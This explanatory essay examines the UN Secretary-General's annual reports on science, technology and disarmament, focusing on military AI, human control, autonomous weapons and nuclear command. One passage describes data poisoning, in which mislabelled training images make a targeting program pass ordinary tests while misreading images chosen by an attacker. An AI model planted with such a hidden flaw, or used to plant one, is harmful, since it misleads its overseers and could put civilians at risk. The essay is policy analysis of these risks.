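# The UN Secretary-General's reports on science, technology and disarmament, and what they say about military AI

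## Where the reports come from and how they are made

Each summer the UN Secretary-General sends the General Assembly a report on new developments in science and technology and their possible effects on international security and disarmament. It covers technologies that armed forces use or may soon use, including artificial intelligence, and the international talks about each one. The Assembly requests the report in a resolution whose main sponsor is India. The Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the part of the UN Secretariat that deals with arms control, drafts the report.

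The report's main audience is the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security and includes every Member State. The UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2018) describes a typical session. Delegates held a general debate from 8 to 18 October 2018, discussed individual subjects until the end of the month, and acted on draft resolutions in early November, with the Secretary-General's report available to them. The full Assembly then takes up the Committee's drafts, usually in December.

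The Secretary-General uses the report to describe, warn and recommend, but it does not bind governments. The Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are also recommendations, so each State is free to ignore a request for action, even a unanimous one.

### The first request and the 1990 report

India brought the subject to the First Committee in 1988. According to UNODA, India's delegate argued that spending on new weapon systems was causing uncertainty and insecurity, and pointed to miniaturisation, lasers, nuclear explosives of graduated power and large-scale computing with micro-electronics. On 7 December 1988 the Assembly adopted resolution 43/77 A by 129 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. In the resolution, the UN General Assembly (1988) complained that nobody had seriously addressed the "qualitative aspect of the arms race", meaning better weapons rather than more of them. It asked the Secretary-General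 to follow new developments with possible military uses, evaluate their impact on international security with the help of expert consultants, and report in 1990. It also invited governments to set up national panels for the same purpose.

For the first report, the Secretariat held a consultative meeting in May 1989, which chose five fields: nuclear technology, space technology, materials, information technology and biotechnology. Artificial intelligence was not among them. Experts wrote separate papers on the military potential of each field. Scientists, strategic analysts, politicians and diplomats from more than 20 countries then discussed the papers at a conference in Sendai, Japan, in April 1990. The Secretary-General sent the finished report, A/45/568, to the General Assembly on 17 October 1990. (In the symbol, A stands for the General Assembly, the first number for its annual session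 and the second for the document.)

### The quarrel over export controls

A second resolution, developed alongside the first, dealt with trade. In the UN General Assembly's *The role of science and technology in the context of international security* (1992), governments discussed international norms for transfers of high technology with military applications. The norms were to respect the needs of peace and security without denying anyone products, services or know-how for peaceful purposes. Both aims are hard to meet with dual-use technology, which has civilian and military applications. For example, a machine tool that cuts turbine blades for an airliner can also cut parts for a missile. A supplier that fears the military use will refuse the sale, and a developing country that wanted the tool for civilian use will see the refusal as holding back its economy. The UN General Assembly's *The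 role of science and technology in the context of international security* (1993) tried to reconcile security with access to technology by adding that commitment to non-proliferation was essential to peaceful transfers.

India's later drafts tended to favour importing States. The 2006 draft, summarised in the United Nations' *Disarmament Committee approves text reaffirming urgency of preventing outer space arms race*, expressed concern about the growth of "ad hoc and exclusive export control regimes". These are groups of supplier States, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree which goods to restrict. A country outside the group is affected by the restrictions but has no say in them. The draft urged all States to negotiate universal and non-discriminatory guidelines instead.

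That language divided the Assembly for years. In 2004, the Committee approved the resolution by 101 votes to 49, with 17 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it by 106 to 48, with 21 abstentions. The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will reported these counts in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote First Committee 2004* (2004). In 2006, the Committee's vote was 107 to 52, with 13 abstentions.

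Brazil abstained in 2006 because it could not support one preambular paragraph in India's draft. Its delegate accepted that science and technology have civilian and military uses and that governments must regulate them. But Brazil considered the regimes' guidelines consistent with binding instruments such as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. On this view the regimes help States carry out obligations they have already accepted, whereas India's draft treated them as a privilege of their members. Neither side disputed the value of a survey of new technology, which was barely part of the argument by then.

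After 2006 India stopped tabling full resolutions. UN General Assembly records list a draft "decision" from India in 2011, and the UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2016) is a single sentence placing the item on the next year's agenda. The Committee adopted this decision without a vote, and the UN General Assembly noted that nobody submitted a document under the item that year. India's argument was also changing. Its delegate Vipul asked governments in his 2013 *Statement by Mr. Vipul, Counsellor, PMI to CD, at the thematic debate* to strengthen national export controls and apply them effectively, while still defending access to technology for development. He also mentioned international concern about "Lethal Autonomous Robots".

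### Resolution 72/28 and the annual series

In 2017 India returned with a full resolution and a larger plan. It proposed a Panel on Science and Security of at most 18 independent experts from research, industry, law, ethics and arms control (Permanent Mission of India, 2017). The panel would meet for five days in Geneva in 2018 and five in New York in 2019, and the Secretary-General would submit its final report in 2020. Its subjects would include artificial intelligence, autonomous systems, synthetic biology, directed energy and additive manufacturing. India wanted the panel to look for gaps between existing forums and to ask whether new technology could make it cheaper to verify disarmament agreements.

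In the revised draft of 26 October, the UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2017), the sponsors asked only for a report from the Secretary-General, not a panel. The report was due at the following session, with an annex of views from Member States. The sponsors also replaced the complaint about exclusive regimes and the call to negotiate universal guidelines with two milder clauses. One recognised the need to regulate transfers in order to address proliferation, "in accordance with relevant international obligations", and the other recognised the need to continue exchanging technology for peaceful uses. India kept its old invitation to States to share technology useful for disarmament.

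Brazil, which had abstained in 2006, was now a sponsor. The other sponsors included Austria, Canada, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the draft, and several of these governments had voted against the older text. The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 72/28 without a vote on 4 December 2017, according to its voting data. No delegation had insisted on a vote, though this doesn't mean that all of them actively supported the text. Still, India had dropped the most divisive part of its text, and the resolution now requested something both camps could use.

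The dispute over export controls moved to another resolution, a Chinese one on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology. According to a 2022 United Nations press release, Pakistan's delegate opposed unjust restrictions on developing countries. The Czech delegate, speaking for the European Union, objected that the Chinese text forced a choice between peaceful use and export controls. In *United Nations General Assembly*, Nam said New Zealand voted against a later version because it would undermine export control regimes. India abstained, according to its Permanent Mission's *India's Explanations of Vote* (2024).

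The current annual series began in 2018 with A/73/177. UNODA lists the editions up to 2024. The 2024 and 2025 editions, both titled *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact*, give their exact dates on their title pages.

| Edition | Assembly session | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Seventy-third | A/73/177 |
| 2019 | Seventy-fourth | A/74/122, with an addendum |
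| 23 July 2020 | Seventy-fifth | A/75/221 |
| 2021 | Seventy-sixth | A/76/182 |
| 2022 | Seventy-seventh | A/77/188 |
| 2023 | Seventy-eighth | A/78/268 |
| 23 July 2024 | Seventy-ninth | A/79/224 |
| 22 July 2025 | Eightieth | A/80/237 |

The first two editions included a section of submissions from governments. The UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2019) requested the 2020 edition without mentioning such a section, and UNODA's list shows government replies only for 2018 and 2019. The later editions therefore give mainly the Secretariat's account of what States think. The Assembly "welcomed" the 2018 edition but only "took note" of the 2019 one, which is a less approving phrase in UN usage.

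Sponsorship stayed broad in 2022, when the UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2022) lists 18 States behind the draft, including Australia, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Israel joined the sponsors in 2023, according to the General Assembly's list for that year. On 4 December 2023 the Assembly again adopted the resolution without a vote, as resolution 78/22, according to the UN General Assembly's *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2023).

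### How the reports are laid out

The United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2020) is a convenient example of these reports. The official text is 20 pages long. Its main chapter has sections on artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, digital technologies, biology and chemistry, aerospace, electromagnetic technologies, and materials. Shorter chapters cover security, the humanitarian consequences of war and existing diplomatic processes, followed by conclusions and recommendations. Some of the research cited in the footnotes comes from inside the UN system, including a study of digital threats from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body. UNODA also prepared an illustrated or "enhanced" version for a wider public, which it presents as part of the Secretary-General's effort to raise awareness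 of new weapon technologies (UNODA, 2020).

In the main chapter, the sections on artificial intelligence and on digital technologies each explain the technology, describe its military or hostile uses, and end with the intergovernmental bodies that deal with it. This last part also helps diplomats see gaps in intergovernmental work. For example, the Secretary-General reported that States had held no dedicated talks about how quantum computing and the dark web affect international security.

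Artificial intelligence was the first topic in the 2020 edition but took up seven paragraphs, or about two pages, while aerospace took up about six pages. The Secretary-General noted that the term had no universally agreed definition, and described machine learning as software that finds patterns in large data sets and makes predictions from them, unlike programs in which a person has written every step. He wrote that more general AI abilities were "arguably still not sophisticated enough" for many of the weapon applications people could imagine. Militaries used autonomy mainly for movement, as in aircraft that land on carriers or refuel in the air, ships that navigate alone, and swarms that coordinate.

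The same list included "decision-making applications" and systems that sort intelligence data, without further discussion. Decision-making applications are now usually called decision support systems. They analyse data and suggest options to a person, who decides. For example, a program might compare drone footage with intercepted calls and suggest a building as a possible target, and an officer would then approve or reject the strike.

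An autonomous weapon system can select a target and apply force to it without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, but the 2020 edition used a common working one based on "critical functions" such as choosing a target and firing. A drone that flies itself but fires only when an operator presses a button would generally not count. The Secretary-General noted that some weapons already in service select and engage targets unaided, though in a limited range of settings. Examples include the close-in guns that defend ships, sentry turrets on contested borders, and certain munitions that pick out a specific target after launch.

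He also sorted autonomous systems by the human's role. A person is "in the loop" if the system needs human input at some point in its task, "on the loop" if it works independently under a supervisor who can intervene, and "out of the loop" if it works without human input or such a supervisor. These labels are useful but coarse, because a supervisor counts as "on the loop" whether they have two seconds or ten minutes to stop an attack.

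The intergovernmental body mentioned at the end of the AI section is the Group of Governmental Experts, which belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty's 2016 review conference set up the Group to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. The Group met each year from 2017 to 2019, adopted its reports by consensus and agreed 11 guiding principles. The treaty's parties then extended its mandate for two years. Agreed text is valuable because the major military powers have accepted it, but the consensus rule also lets a single State hold up any text it objects to.

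Those seven paragraphs do not mention AI in the command of nuclear weapons or analyze whether a machine could follow the law of war, both of which are central to the 2024 report.

### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever weapon the attacker uses. Three of its rules recur in the debate on military AI:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A gunner may fire on an artillery battery but not on the village school beside it.
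- **Proportionality.** Even against a lawful target, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander who expects a bomb on one parked army truck to bring down a full apartment block must not drop it.
- **Precaution.** Those who plan an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. If an arms factory employs civilians by day and stands empty at night, and the delay costs nothing militarily, the planners should strike at night.

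## The 2024 report: targeting, human control and nuclear weapons

The 2024 report, A/79/224, has 19 pages and 100 numbered paragraphs. The United Nations Secretary-General discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in two main parts. Paragraphs 5 to 10 concern AI in general, and especially its use in choosing targets. Paragraphs 72 to 94 concern "convergence", which is when technologies combine and one changes the risks or benefits of another, as when AI is used in the command of nuclear weapons.

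Most of what the Secretary-General wrote about AI concerns possibilities rather than events. The only footnote in paragraphs 5 to 10 cites no research. In paragraph 6 he mentioned increasing reports that States were using AI-enabled systems for military purposes, and growing concern that non-State actors would acquire them, but he named no State, system or conflict. He added that companies in a small number of States do most AI research, and that the technology is hard to monitor because it changes quickly and has no physical form.

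### Errors in targeting

The report's main legal argument, in paragraph 7, begins with testing. Governments generally accept that military AI should be "robust", meaning technically reliable and safe. But soldiers will probably use a system in different conditions from those in which engineers tested it, so a system that does well in tests may not do well on the battlefield.

The Secretary-General cited no source for this, but a study in his later footnotes, *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), explains the technical problem. Puscas, a researcher at UNIDIR, calls it brittleness, meaning that software works well within the conditions it learned from and can fail abruptly outside them. For example, a program that has learned to recognise ships from thousands of images may miss a ship in unusual weather. Puscas drew on technical papers to describe this weakness and noted that large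 language models cope better with new situations, though they bring other safety problems. The military accidents in the study are invented scenarios, such as a drone that loses its way over cluttered terrain and strays across a tense border. There is good reason to expect such failures in war, but neither Puscas nor the Secretary-General indicates how often they happen.

After discussing unreliable software, the Secretary-General turned to the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to spare civilians. He named faulty data, errors in pattern recognition and a lack of context as possible causes of unlawful attacks. Old data could leave a building listed as a barracks after families have moved in. A recognition error could cause software to identify an irrigation pipe as a rocket launcher. Software without context could correctly detect a man with a rifle but miss that he is surrendering.

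He applied this argument to decision support systems as well as to autonomous weapons. A person who approves each strike may not catch the mistake. An officer who sees only the label "launcher" has little to check it against, and people tend to trust a machine that has usually been right, which Puscas discusses as automation bias. In paragraph 9 the Secretary-General also reported the Group of Governmental Experts' view that the data behind autonomous weapons can perpetuate or amplify social bias, including gender and racial bias, and so affect compliance with the law.

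The Secretary-General also wrote that AI enabling targeting "on a large or indiscriminate scale" may challenge the rules of proportionality and precaution, but he did not explain how. This is probably because both rules require a judgement about each attack, which takes time. A staff with ten hours a day to review targets can spend an hour on each of ten targets, but only six minutes on each of a hundred. On this reading, the danger comes from the pace of the campaign, and a commander could avoid it by adding reviewers or approving fewer strikes. Supporters of military AI would add that software could help with precaution by, for example, estimating how many civilians are near a target. The Secretary-General did not consider that possibility in these paragraphs.

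### Language models and open release

Paragraph 8 is about large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and which users can adapt to many tasks, including military ones. The Secretary-General saw a risk that people would deliberately use them to create new weapons. He also saw risks in military applications "even when the technology is used by responsible actors". He gave no example, but Puscas does. Intelligence agencies rely heavily on public sources, so if false material fills those sources, AI tools that summarise them may pass the errors on to military planners, even if nobody in the agency has acted badly.

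When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, outsiders can study and improve it, but misuse becomes harder to control because the developer can't recall the copies or see what users do with them. The Secretary-General described a trade-off between a tradition of openness that supports innovation and the need for oversight. He qualified the warning about misuse in the section's only footnote, noting that experts were still debating how much advantage open models give malicious users. To settle that, researchers would have to compare what the same attacker achieves with an open model and with a search engine, textbooks or a closed model. The Secretary-General cited no such comparison and recommended neither restricting open release nor protecting it.

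### Autonomous weapons and the effect of jamming

AI is not a prerequisite for an autonomous weapon, as the Secretary-General noted in paragraph 74. A ship's gun can fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed, following a fixed rule that an engineer wrote decades ago. But AI can extend what such weapons do, and paragraph 75 lists five potential uses:

- processing data from radars, satellites and other sensors almost at once, to recognise and classify targets;
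- navigating and adapting to varied terrain, including the timing of firing and detonation;
- analysing threats, then either selecting a course of action or offering options to a human operator;
- learning from earlier missions;
- using language processing and computer vision to help people and machines work together.

The list has no footnotes, and some of its items make his other arguments more urgent. If a weapon keeps learning after its tests, the test results no longer fully describe it. And if the same threat-analysis software can either make decisions or advise the people who make them, a software setting may be all that separates an autonomous weapon from a decision support system.

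Outside the AI sections, the Secretary-General wrote that armies want more autonomy partly because an enemy can disrupt the signals drones rely on. Operators control many drones by radio, and the drones often find their position by satellite. An enemy can jam those signals with noise or spoof them with false ones. According to Grand-Clément (2023), in *Uncrewed Aerial, Ground, and Maritime Systems*, the UNIDIR survey cited in paragraph 13, jamming affects uncrewed vehicles more than crewed ones because nobody on board can take manual control. In the same paragraph, the Secretary-General wrote that AI could increase a drone's autonomy and reduce its reliance on vulnerable links. In paragraph 62, he wrote that forces were already using electronic warfare to disconnect drones from their ground stations, and that greater autonomy was already counteracting this.

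Suppose an operator sends a drone to destroy a tank, and jamming cuts the link two kilometres short of it. The designers could let the drone navigate alone by comparing the ground below with a stored map, which replaces only the operator's steering. They could also let it lock on to the tank the operator has already chosen, but then the operator can't call off the attack if a bus stops beside the tank. Or they could let the drone search the area and strike any vehicle that looks like a tank. Software then selects the target, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon under the common working definition. Each of these changes helps against jamming, and a designer can move from one to the next without intending to remove human control.

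The evidence that jamming encourages autonomy is firmer for navigation and object identification than for the use of weapons. Grand-Clément uses "autonomy" to mean AI in the first two and expressly excludes the third. UNIDIR made the connection to weapons in 2026, when its briefing *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* described lethal autonomous weapons as one response to interference with communications. The briefing also mentioned fibre-optic cables, which a drone can unroll behind it to carry the operator's commands without radio. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong motive for autonomy, but they have other ways to respond to it.

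### The dispute over human control

In paragraphs 76 and 77, the Secretary-General reported that governments disagree about how much of the operator's work software can take over before nobody is in control, and even about what to call that control. He kept "human control" in quotation marks and listed alternatives in a footnote, among them "meaningful human control", "human oversight" and "appropriate human judgment". The choice of words can decide whether a weapon is acceptable. A government that asks for appropriate judgment might accept the drone that locks on to a chosen tank, because a person made the judgment before the link failed, but a government that wants people to be able to intervene would not.

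Many States in the Group of Governmental Experts had said that weapons operating entirely without human control "may not be legally or ethically acceptable". This covers only the extreme case, and States still disagreed about how much control they wanted at each stage of a weapon's "life cycle", from before design work begins to decommissioning. For example, engineers exercise some control when they restrict a weapon to certain kinds of target, and commanders do so when they limit the area and duration of an attack. Some governments may consider these limits sufficient, while others want a person to supervise the strike itself.

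They also disagreed about whether international humanitarian law requires human control at all. The Secretary-General did not say who held which view or why, but the main disagreement is probably over whether the law governs only the outcome of an attack or also who makes the decision. If only the outcome matters, a machine that spares civilians at least as reliably as a soldier could comply, and governments need good testing more than new rules. If a person must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, no level of accuracy is enough, because a machine can't discharge a commander's duty.

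In these paragraphs the Secretary-General described the dispute without taking a side. A/79/224 mainly refers readers to *A New Agenda for Peace*, his 2023 policy brief, for his own position. He was much more direct in a separate 2024 report on lethal autonomous weapons, A/79/88, which drew on the views of 47 States and groups of States. According to UNODA, that report repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and can't comply with humanitarian law, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons.

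### Poisoned data, pathogens and chemicals

The convergence chapter also covers attacks on AI systems. Paragraph 81 describes data poisoning, in which an attacker adds false or misleading examples to a program's training data. An enemy who slipped mislabelled photographs into that data might teach a targeting program to overlook certain tanks or to classify a hospital as a command post. The program could then pass ordinary tests and fail only on the images the attacker intended it to misread.

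On cyberattacks in general, the Secretary-General wrote that AI helps defenders spot phishing and malicious software by their unusual patterns, but can also help attackers write harmful code and find weaknesses. Citing Puscas, he accepted that language models did not create these dangers, though they may increase them.

On biology, he wrote that AI can find patterns in health data and speed up the design of proteins and drugs. In paragraphs 85 and 86 he warned that it could also make biological weapons cheaper and technically easier to develop, and that protein design could make pathogens more virulent or more resistant. Puscas suggests that AI may make development easier by reducing the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that laboratory workers pick up by doing the work.

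His sources support his argument about civilian uses better than his argument about military ones. He attached one footnote with four links to the passage on protein design and drug discovery. Three of the links, including a product page from the chip company Nvidia, concern drug development. He gave no source for the claim that AI could help people synthesise and spread a biological agent as well as design it. That claim matters because an attacker can't use a design without being able to produce the agent and keep it alive.

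Paragraph 87 covers chemical synthesis, which AI-driven robots can assist with or carry out entirely. The Secretary-General expected lower costs and shorter production times. He also feared, again without citing a case, that fully automated equipment would allow non-specialists to make dangerous substances in secret, which would complicate the work of inspectors.

### Nuclear command and control

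Nuclear command and control is the system of people, procedures and equipment through which a government learns of an attack, decides how to respond and sends the order. In paragraph 89 the Secretary-General recalled that States first developed nuclear weapons when computing was new, and so gave little thought to hacking or AI. He then described several ways hacking and AI could lead to a nuclear war nobody had planned.

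One risk is a false alarm. Early warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missile launches. An attacker could hack such a system or feed it false signals so that officers see an attack that isn't happening, and AI could make the deception more sophisticated. An intrusion could also be misread when the intruder has no interest in nuclear weapons. Some early warning systems also serve conventional forces, so a government that finds an intruder in one during a war may conclude that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. If it fears losing its own nuclear weapons, it may feel compelled to use them first.

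Using AI in the system would add another problem, because many AI programs are "black boxes" whose users can see the inputs and outputs but can't follow the steps between. Suppose a program reports a 90 per cent probability of an incoming attack. If officers can't find out why, they can't tell a real launch from the effect of poisoned data, and they must pass on or reject a warning they can't check. The Secretary-General argued in paragraph 94 that this undermines the credibility of information leaders would use to make a nuclear decision.

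In the same paragraph, the Secretary-General argued that AI-enabled actions can outpace people, so leaders may have less time to question a warning or telephone the other side, and may escalate by mistake. AI could also give leaders more time. If software completes in seconds an analysis that used to take ten minutes, a president could gain ten minutes to think. Whether leaders gain or lose time depends on whether they keep the minutes saved or shorten their procedures to match a faster opponent. The Secretary-General considered only the loss. He used the phrase "catastrophic consequences" only for systems in which AI controls nuclear weapons autonomously or is authorized in advance to launch them.

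The Secretary-General's evidence is better for hacking than for AI. He drew on a 2017 UNIDIR study that lists ten vulnerable points in nuclear weapons systems, from communications with submarines to satellite positioning data, with AI-enabled command systems last. For the specific dangers of AI, he cited a definition of "black box" and working papers by States, but no incident or experiment. This is partly because, as Puscas explains, governments do not disclose how far they have integrated AI into nuclear command. In 2023, Puscas expected them to move slowly because the technology was too vulnerable and unpredictable, though early warning looked like an attractive use.

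The argument is therefore conditional, but it has some historical support. According to Puscas, human leaders under great tension have more often than not looked for a way to avoid war, and accidental wars have been relatively rare. An automated system would respond without that reluctance. Puscas imagines an air defence program that mistakes a glare on the horizon for a missile and launches interceptors within eight seconds, and another country's sensors then report the interceptors as an attack. Puscas also describes a danger that the Secretary-General left out. Even if no government puts AI into its nuclear command, AI could improve conventional weapons so much that a State no longer trusts its nuclear forces to survive a first strike.

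In response to these dangers, the Secretary-General pointed to a pledge by three nuclear-weapon States. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is valuable because it means the promise covers the information behind a launch order as well as the order itself. But the three States did not define "critical", and an officer could remain formally in control while relying on an analysis that only a machine has made.

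The Secretary-General also connected the pledge with AI more closely than France, the United Kingdom and the United States had. He presented it as a way to avoid the outcomes he had just described. The three countries did not mention AI in their working paper, and they called human control "long-standing policy". They also promised to give leaders enough time to gather information and consider their options in a crisis. That promise would have answered the Secretary-General's point about speed, but he did not cite it. Russia and China made no such promise in the paper, which provides no way to check compliance. In December 2025, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control and oversight in this field, according to the United Nations.

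### The missing forum and the recommendations

In paragraph 10 the Secretary-General found that no intergovernmental process under UN auspices covered the responsible life cycle of military AI. The Group of Governmental Experts was discussing lethal autonomous weapons, and a working group on digital security was hearing views on AI and cyberattacks, but neither had a mandate for military AI as a whole. A program that recommends targets to an officer could fall outside both, even though the Secretary-General had just warned that such programs might lead to unlawful attacks. The finding in paragraph 10 is one of the few claims in the AI section that a reader can easily verify. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* confirms that governments had discussed the subject in smaller groups outside the UN before the General Assembly took it up later in 2024.

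His recommendations, in paragraphs 95 to 100, are mild compared with his warnings. He asked States to identify forums where they could discuss how the technologies interact. He drew attention to the Disarmament Commission, a UN body open to all Member States, which had agreed to consider emerging technologies from 2024 to 2026. He wanted UN bodies to keep involving companies and academics, with fair representation of regions, women and men. He also encouraged States to build regular reviews of science and technology into the work of disarmament bodies and treaties, and to use those reviews to look for technologies that amplify social bias.

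None of these proposals sets a testing standard for military AI, a minimum of human control or a limit on AI in nuclear command. The Secretary-General came closest in paragraph 99, where he urged States to act on his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* at the Summit of the Future that September. That paragraph does not repeat the brief's proposals on weapons, so a State could support the 2024 report without accepting any particular restriction.

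Finally, in paragraph 100, he recommended that the Assembly continue to request an updated report every year. In the Pact for the Future, the outcome document of the September summit, states undertook to keep assessing the risks of military AI and asked the Secretary-General for continuing updates on new technologies, according to UNODA.

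## The 2025 report: what was added and what was dropped

Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, governments gave the annual report a second mandate. Paragraph 48(e) of the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) requests updates and mentions the report by title. This request has no end date, while the General Assembly has to renew India's request every year. The United Nations' *Action 27(e)*, a web page that tracks progress on the Pact, lists the 2025 edition as a completed milestone.

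The Assembly also renewed India's request. Seventeen States joined India in submitting the draft in October 2024, and 26 more signed on later, according to the UN General Assembly. The First Committee adopted it without a vote on 6 November. The draft became resolution 79/23, in which governments asked for "an updated report on the matter" but did not prescribe its contents, so UNODA could decide which subjects to keep.

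### A separate report on military AI

In the 2024 report, the Secretary-General had found no UN process that dealt with military AI as a whole. On 24 December 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on the subject, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). The Assembly took note of the 2024 report, affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". A program that recommends targets to an officer was now on the UN's agenda, even if it fell outside the mandate of the Group of Governmental Experts. The Assembly requested a report and encouraged States to hold exchanges,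 but it created no new body.

The Secretary-General published *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (A/80/78) on 5 June 2025. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, it was the first report by a Secretary-General on military AI. UNODA had written to every Member State on 12 February and reproduced the replies it received by 11 April. They came from 31 Member States, the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross, campaign groups, academics and Microsoft, among others. The 31 included China, France, India, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The annexed replies take up most of the report's 151 pages.

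A/80/78 and the annual report therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. Most of A/80/78 summarises what governments told the Secretary-General, usually as the view of "several States". Its statement that AI could improve compliance with humanitarian law, for example, records an opinion held by governments and doesn't establish that AI has this effect. The annexes show which governments hold it. The annual report is the Secretariat's own overview, with footnotes to research.

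The UN Secretary-General reported that many States considered human control important at all times. Others found terms such as "meaningful human control" too poorly defined, and one objection was that the concept could hamper legitimate research. He gave his own opinions only in the last 12 paragraphs, where he called machines with the power and discretion to kill people "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He also urged all nuclear-armed States to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

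### The AI section of the 2025 report

The 2025 report, A/80/237, followed about seven weeks later. It has 17 pages and 91 paragraphs, slightly fewer than the 2024 report. Its section on AI and autonomy covers paragraphs 5 to 11.

The 2025 report begins with a definition of AI, which the 2024 report lacks. The Secretary-General noted that no definition is universally agreed, then described AI broadly as systems that people design and train to learn, solve problems, make predictions and decisions, and perform tasks that seem to require human-like intelligence. UNODA's website has nearly the same wording. This definition is enough for a general reader but would be difficult to use in a treaty. A ship's gun that fires by a fixed rule probably wouldn't count as AI, because nobody trained it.

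In paragraph 6 he was more specific about military use than in 2024, when he had mentioned only "increasing reports". He wrote that some States had already tested or fielded five kinds of AI-enabled system:

- drones and other uncrewed vehicles that can navigate alone;
- vehicles that coordinate their movements, including swarms;
- software that collects, sorts and analyses intelligence;
- tools for attacking or defending computer networks;
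- simulation and training programs.

The list has no footnote, names no State and does not distinguish systems in service from those still in trials. Much of it is not new, since navigation, swarms and the sorting of intelligence also appeared in the 2020 edition. Just before the list, the Secretary-General mentioned decision support systems, but only as an example of what AI can do for a military operation. He did not discuss what happens when such a system recommends the wrong target.

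The Secretary-General gave more attention to data in the 2025 report. In paragraphs 7 and 8 he wrote that large amounts of good data can make military AI more reliable, and he listed the obstacles: harmful bias, unreliable sensors, too little representative data from different settings, and weak protection against unauthorised access. Engineers are developing synthetic data, which they generate artificially, and proxy data, which stands in for information they can't obtain. For example, a navy with 20 photographs of a rare submarine might create thousands of computer images of it in different seas and weather. These could help a recognition program, but if the submarine's wake is wrong throughout the images, the program will learn the error. The Secretary-General mentioned synthetic data but didn't discuss this weakness.

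In paragraph 9, the Secretary-General called it "critical" to govern a system over its whole life, which he said means finding points at which to intervene, from design to decommissioning. For example, a defence ministry could refuse to buy a system that fails its tests, and a commander could restrict where soldiers use a system already in service. He added that a growing number of States had adopted national strategies for this, but did not name or count them. He left out the dispute over how much human control each stage requires, which he had reported in 2024.

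All four footnotes in the AI section cite work by UNIDIR researchers. Yasmin Afina wrote or co-wrote each publication, though the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a separate institute, published one of them. This is an improvement on the 2024 AI section, but the range of sources is still narrow. UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (2025) describes the institute as voluntarily funded and lists seven governments and Microsoft as supporters of its technology programme. None of this makes the research wrong, but the Secretariat relied on one author, from an institute inside the UN, for its general account of military AI, and cited no engineers, armed forces or critics in that section.

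### Two mistakes about the diplomacy

At the end of the AI section, the Secretary-General replaced his 2024 finding that no UN process existed with a reference to resolution 79/239 and A/80/78. He dated the resolution 12 December 2024, but the Assembly adopted it on 24 December.

A second mistake could mislead readers more seriously. In paragraph 11, the Secretary-General wrote that "open informal negotiations" on lethal autonomous weapons took place on 12 and 13 May 2025, but the General Assembly had agreed to consultations, not negotiations. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), resolution 79/62, provided for two days of "open informal consultations" in New York on his earlier report, A/79/88. The vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to United Nations records.

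Negotiators bargain over a text that may later bind their governments, whereas delegates at a consultation exchange views. The difference matters because governments had fought over it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024), the resolution does not mandate treaty negotiations because a few States, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them.

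A/80/237 uses "negotiations" for the May meetings, which is probably a drafting slip. UNODA called them "informal consultations" throughout its page for the meetings and listed sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions, but none on drafting a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition that wants a treaty, also called them consultations in *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*, which reported that 96 States took part. The General Assembly used the same word in a later resolution. A diplomat who relied on A/80/237 alone could conclude that treaty talks had begun in New York.

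### AI in drones, networks and laboratories

The 2025 report's remaining passages on AI are spread across the chapters on other technologies. In 2024, the Secretary-General wrote that AI "could" reduce drones' reliance on vulnerable communication links. In paragraph 15 of the 2025 report, he wrote that electronic warfare "is leading to" more use of AI for this purpose. He cited no source for the stronger claim and did not say whether the AI only steers the drone or also chooses what it attacks.

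AI also helps the side doing the jamming. Paragraph 61 introduces cognitive electronic warfare, in which software senses the signals around it, analyses them and adapts in real time without waiting for an operator. An older jammer might have a library of known enemy signals, so a drone could escape by switching to a new one. A cognitive jammer could detect the switch and respond within moments. This gives the drone's designers a stronger reason to make it work without a radio link. The Secretary-General described part of this cycle when he wrote that electronic warfare was driving the development of systems that resist it.

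Paragraph 23, on network security, condenses the 2024 discussion of how AI helps both defenders and attackers. The Secretary-General noted that States had discussed the security of AI systems and their training data, but no longer described data poisoning or deepfake videos.

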